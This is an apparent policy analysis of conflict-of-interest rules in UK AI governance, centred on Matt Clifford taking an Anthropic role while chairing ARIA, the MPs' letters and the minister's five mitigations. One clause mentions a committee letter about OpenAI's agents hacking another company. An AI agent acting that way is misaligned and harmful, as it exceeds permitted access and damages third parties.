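There are good reasons not to publish everything. A list of shareholdings reveals how wealthy someone is, and often something about their family's finances. Some of AISI's staff came from the intelligence agencies, The Star reported, and may have security reasons for keeping their personal details private. Disclosure could also make recruitment harder. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that companies were offering the people he wanted ten times as much to stay. Researchers might refuse a pay cut like that if they also had to publish their investments, and AISI would then know less about the models it tests.

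The sums can, however, be large enough to matter. Suppose a researcher earning £145,000, AISI's top salary below senior leadership, also owns £2 million of shares in a frontier lab. A 10% fall in the share price after a bad test result would cost that researcher £200,000, more than a year's pay. Most people in that position would probably still report the result honestly, but the public cannot tell whether anyone at AISI has such a conflict.

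Publishing a register of interests also helps to catch mistakes. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford's published register left out his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an investment firm focused on AI. DSIT said that he had left, but the firm said he had stepped down only that week, after the journalists began asking questions. The register depends on what people declare, but outsiders could spot this omission by comparing it with the firm's website.

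Junior staff have the strongest claim to privacy because they do not decide what AISI tests or publishes. The government could publish how many of them own shares in the companies AISI tests, how many have sold such shares and how many stay out of particular tests. These totals would identify nobody if the groups were large enough. The government could also publish a rule that nobody tests a model made by a company in which they own shares.

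Senior staff are different, because they have more influence and AISI already advertises their names and former employers. If the Cabinet Office follows DSIT's practice, a public register should include the interests of the new vice-chair, Jade Leung, if ministers appointed her directly, but not if she is formally an employee. That distinction makes little sense, because any conflict of interest would be the same either way.

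## Moving from government posts to AI companies: the Matt Clifford case

Ian Hogarth already owned his AI investments when the government appointed him. A conflict of interest can also arise later, when someone in a public role takes a second job at an AI company or joins one after leaving government. The Lords committee's 2024 proposal for more disclosure, with a public statement within six months of appointment, suited people who arrived with investments but did not deal with jobs taken after appointment.

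These conflicts need different remedies. An investor can remove the conflict by selling shares, while someone whose job clashes with a public role has to stay out of some decisions or give up one of the positions. Neither remedy helps once a person has left government, when the danger is that the new employer gains inside information or easy access to the person's former colleagues.

Matt Clifford has faced all of these problems. He had outside interests when he reviewed AI policy for the government in 2024. In September 2026 he took a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, the research funding agency. He resigned from ARIA within a week but kept the Anthropic job.

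### The rules on second jobs and later jobs

The chair of a body like ARIA must follow the government's Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. Under the code, members must avoid conflicts of interest, including perceived ones, declare relevant interests, and withdraw from matters in which they have a financial interest. The code does not ban outside jobs, and a ban would be impractical because many board posts are part-time. ARIA's own policy is also flexible. When someone reports a conflict, the agency discusses with them which mitigations might be "effective and proportionate".

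The Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that ministers, civil servants and special advisers (ministers' political appointees) take after leaving government. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. It could set conditions but could not block an appointment. The government then closed ACOBA and moved former ministers' cases to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and those of senior officials and special advisers to the Civil Service Commission.

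One of ACOBA's last cases concerned Rishi Sunak, who became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic 15 months after leaving office as prime minister. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) noted that he had set up AISI and hosted the AI Safety Summit, and that some of his policies could have benefited Anthropic. But he had made no decisions specific to the company, so ACOBA did not think the job could reasonably look like a reward. It also thought his inside knowledge had lost value since the change of government.

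ACOBA was more worried about access. Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with the government on its behalf for two years after leaving office. His work was limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Those limits expired in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak had described the role as similar to an internal think tank and said he would give his pay to charity, so the conditions probably made little difference to him or Anthropic.

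They would have burdened Liam Booth-Smith more. Sunak's former chief of staff, he took a job in external affairs at Anthropic, and ACOBA's *Advice letter* told him not to approach ministers, advisers or officials about policy on the company's behalf. Such moves have become common. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* also lists George Osborne, a former chancellor, who joined OpenAI.

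### Clifford's work for the government

Clifford became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The following year he helped the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, organise the AI Safety Summit, Sifted reported. He was still chairing ARIA when the Labour government recruited him to write its AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which led to the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. He also served as Keir Starmer's AI adviser until 2025.

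Clifford's outside interests first became an issue during his work on the Action Plan. Someone who requested his declaration of interests in September 2024 described him as a shareholder in Faculty, the AI consultancy whose shares Hogarth had sold. DSIT replied that its Permanent Secretary had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" with Clifford for the review. The request also led DSIT to release his terms of appointment, which set out these mitigations, about three months before the plan came out.

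### The Anthropic job and the resignation

In July 2026 the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over responsibility for ARIA. The department was still settling in when officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. On 22 July, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had written a letter asking what the changes announced that week meant. Beyond the Vote (2026) reproduces part of the letter.

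They assessed whether Clifford could stay at ARIA under the code for board members, according to a later letter from the science minister, McDonald. In August, BIST's Interim Permanent Secretary agreed mitigations that would allow him to stay. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that people could see as benefiting Anthropic, and there would be safeguards to stop the company from gaining an advantage through information he obtained at ARIA. The government did not announce the arrangement.

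The job became public on 2 September. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that Clifford would be managing director for international affairs, leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. Anthropic said he would join a 70-person policy and global affairs team and help it to keep "productive relationships with governments in every region". The role did not exclude Britain. ACOBA had told Sunak not to contact the British government for Anthropic, but Clifford's new job consisted largely of dealing with governments, and he still held a public post.

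Two days later, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is mostly about OpenAI's agents hacking another company, but it also contains four questions about Clifford. Onwurah called his new job "a global lobbying role" and wrote that his plan to stay at ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect ARIA's independence and how it would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve.

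On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said important questions remained.

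The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford to resign, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Clifford presented the decision as his own. He also insisted that nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts could be true, since he could have felt the pressure without being asked to resign.

Clifford also said in his statement that he had completed his first full term in August. The government therefore had a natural opportunity to change the chair in the same month it agreed the mitigations. Ministers may have decided on another term before they knew about Anthropic, but they could still have reconsidered.

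Byrne wrote to Reynolds on the day of the announcement. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what the arrangement was and what criteria the department had used to approve it. He also asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look, whether it would publish its assessment and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies. Byrne complained that nobody had directly told his committee, which scrutinises BIST, about the resignation. He wanted an answer by 11 September, but the government does not appear to have published one.

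### The minister's reply

The fullest official account is the letter that McDonald sent to Onwurah on 18 September. Narayan was to reply separately about AI safety. McDonald set out five mitigations for the period up to 6 November:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.
- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA had to avoid sharing sensitive information inappropriately.
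- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of discussions about possible ones.
- He could not use his position, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and report any concerns.

ARIA also had to report to BIST every fortnight on any use of these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

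These safeguards look stricter than the ones from August, though McDonald only summarised the earlier set. If they were stricter, the government imposed tougher conditions on the chair when he was leaving in two months than when he planned to stay. Officials may have underestimated the problem in August, or they may have known by September that MPs would read the list.

Most of the measures relied on Clifford's judgement. He had to recognise when a decision might benefit Anthropic and avoid using what he knew from ARIA in his other job. The ban on partnerships was the firmest measure because anybody could check whether ARIA had signed one. The fortnightly reports helped but could not show what Clifford had said in a meeting at Anthropic.

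McDonald called the measures a "comprehensive framework" for managing the conflict. He did not say when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by recusal, as Onwurah had asked, or publish the August assessment or its criteria. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee therefore did not learn why the department had thought the arrangement acceptable.

The minister asked officials to review how BIST manages conflicts of interest and to consider how to strengthen the process. This was narrower than the review Byrne had suggested, because it did not cover the rules on moving from government to technology companies. McDonald gave no deadline and did not promise to publish the findings. BIST was also to start looking for a new chair, but McDonald did not say who would run ARIA's board if the search took more than two months. It is unclear whether the government has since chosen a successor.

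### Whether Clifford could have stayed

Anthropic defended the original arrangement on the day it announced the job. According to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026), the company said that Clifford would recuse himself from anything involving Anthropic, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this, and that ARIA's executives made the agency's procurement and programme spending decisions. Clifford argued that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for control over how societies use the technology.

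Anthropic's point about spending is a good answer to the suspicion that Clifford would direct public money to his employer, because a chair who does not choose the grants has limited power to do that. Onwurah, Byrne and McDonald do not allege in their letters that he favoured Anthropic, or that ARIA gave the company anything improperly.

The defence is weaker on confidential information. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, an opinion article for openDemocracy, argued that an Anthropic executive should not have access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling listed four start-ups that Anthropic had bought, including the biotechnology firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. If ARIA's board heard that a company it funded was about to run out of money while Anthropic was negotiating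 to buy that company, Clifford would know that Anthropic could probably offer less. Even if he kept the secret, he might find it hard to give his colleagues neutral advice on the price.

Recusal is also awkward for a chair. Onwurah described much of ARIA's research as related to AI or dependent on it, so staying out of every decision that might affect Anthropic or its competitors would have kept Clifford from a large part of the work he was supposed to oversee. A narrower recusal, covering only items that named Anthropic, would still have let him vote on whether to fund a British rival. The department wanted an arrangement that managed the conflict while letting him carry out his "full responsibilities", which may not have been possible.

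The critics had the better case on whether Clifford should keep both jobs. His experience was presumably valuable to ARIA, but the government could find another chair, and the conflict of interest was likely to recur for as long as he stayed. A short handover was easier to justify because it gave ARIA some continuity and the board knew what he was not allowed to do.

Darling also objected to Clifford's contacts, complaining that British start-ups would now compete for government contracts with a company whose lobbyist had the phone number of every important politician and official. That is probably an exaggeration, but Clifford's resignation from ARIA did not address the problem. He had gained many of his contacts by advising prime ministers, and he took them with him to Anthropic.

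### How the Lords committee's proposals would have worked

The letters from Onwurah, Byrne and McDonald do not mention the Lords report, which was presumably not written with a chair who takes a second job in mind. The report's disclosure proposals can still be applied to the dates in Clifford's case. In the table, the six months for confirming that mitigations are complete run from the day officials learned about the job, because counting from Clifford's appointment to ARIA would put the deadline in January 2023.

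| Rule | When the public would learn of the mitigations | Clifford's position by then |
|---|---|---|
| Statement within six months | By 31 January 2027 | Due to have left ARIA almost three months earlier |
| Publication as soon as officials agree the mitigations | August 2026 | Chair of ARIA, with the Anthropic job still unannounced |
| Publication when the new job becomes public | 2 September 2026 | Chair of ARIA and planning to stay |
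| What actually happened | In outline from Anthropic on 2 September, in more detail from McDonald on 18 September | Already resigned by the time of McDonald's letter |

The six-month deadline would have been useless here. It also suits only mitigations that can be completed, such as selling shares. Clifford would have had to recuse himself from decisions for as long as he held both jobs, so the department could never have called the mitigations complete.

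The government could have let Clifford keep the chair only if it published the mitigations no later than the day his job became public. It would then have had to explain its own decision on 2 September, instead of leaving Anthropic to do so. Publishing them in August would have exposed the arrangement immediately, but people need some privacy while they negotiate a job, and Anthropic may not have been ready to announce the appointment.

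Earlier publication probably would not have saved the arrangement. Onwurah objected within two days, knowing roughly what it was, and the details McDonald later provided would have been unlikely to change her mind. The main benefit would have come before the decision, because officials who know they must publish a decision have a reason to ask how it will look. The outside critique that the Lords committee wanted for AI policy could have had a similar effect, since almost any sceptical outsider would have raised Onwurah's objection in August.

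None of this would restrain Clifford after he left ARIA. McDonald's five mitigations applied only until 6 November, and even then they did not explicitly stop Clifford from lobbying ministers for Anthropic. A two-year ban like Sunak's, counted from the end of Clifford's work for Starmer, would have lasted into 2027 and kept him from an important part of his new job in Britain. McDonald did not mention the Business Appointment Rules or say whether anyone had considered such a ban.
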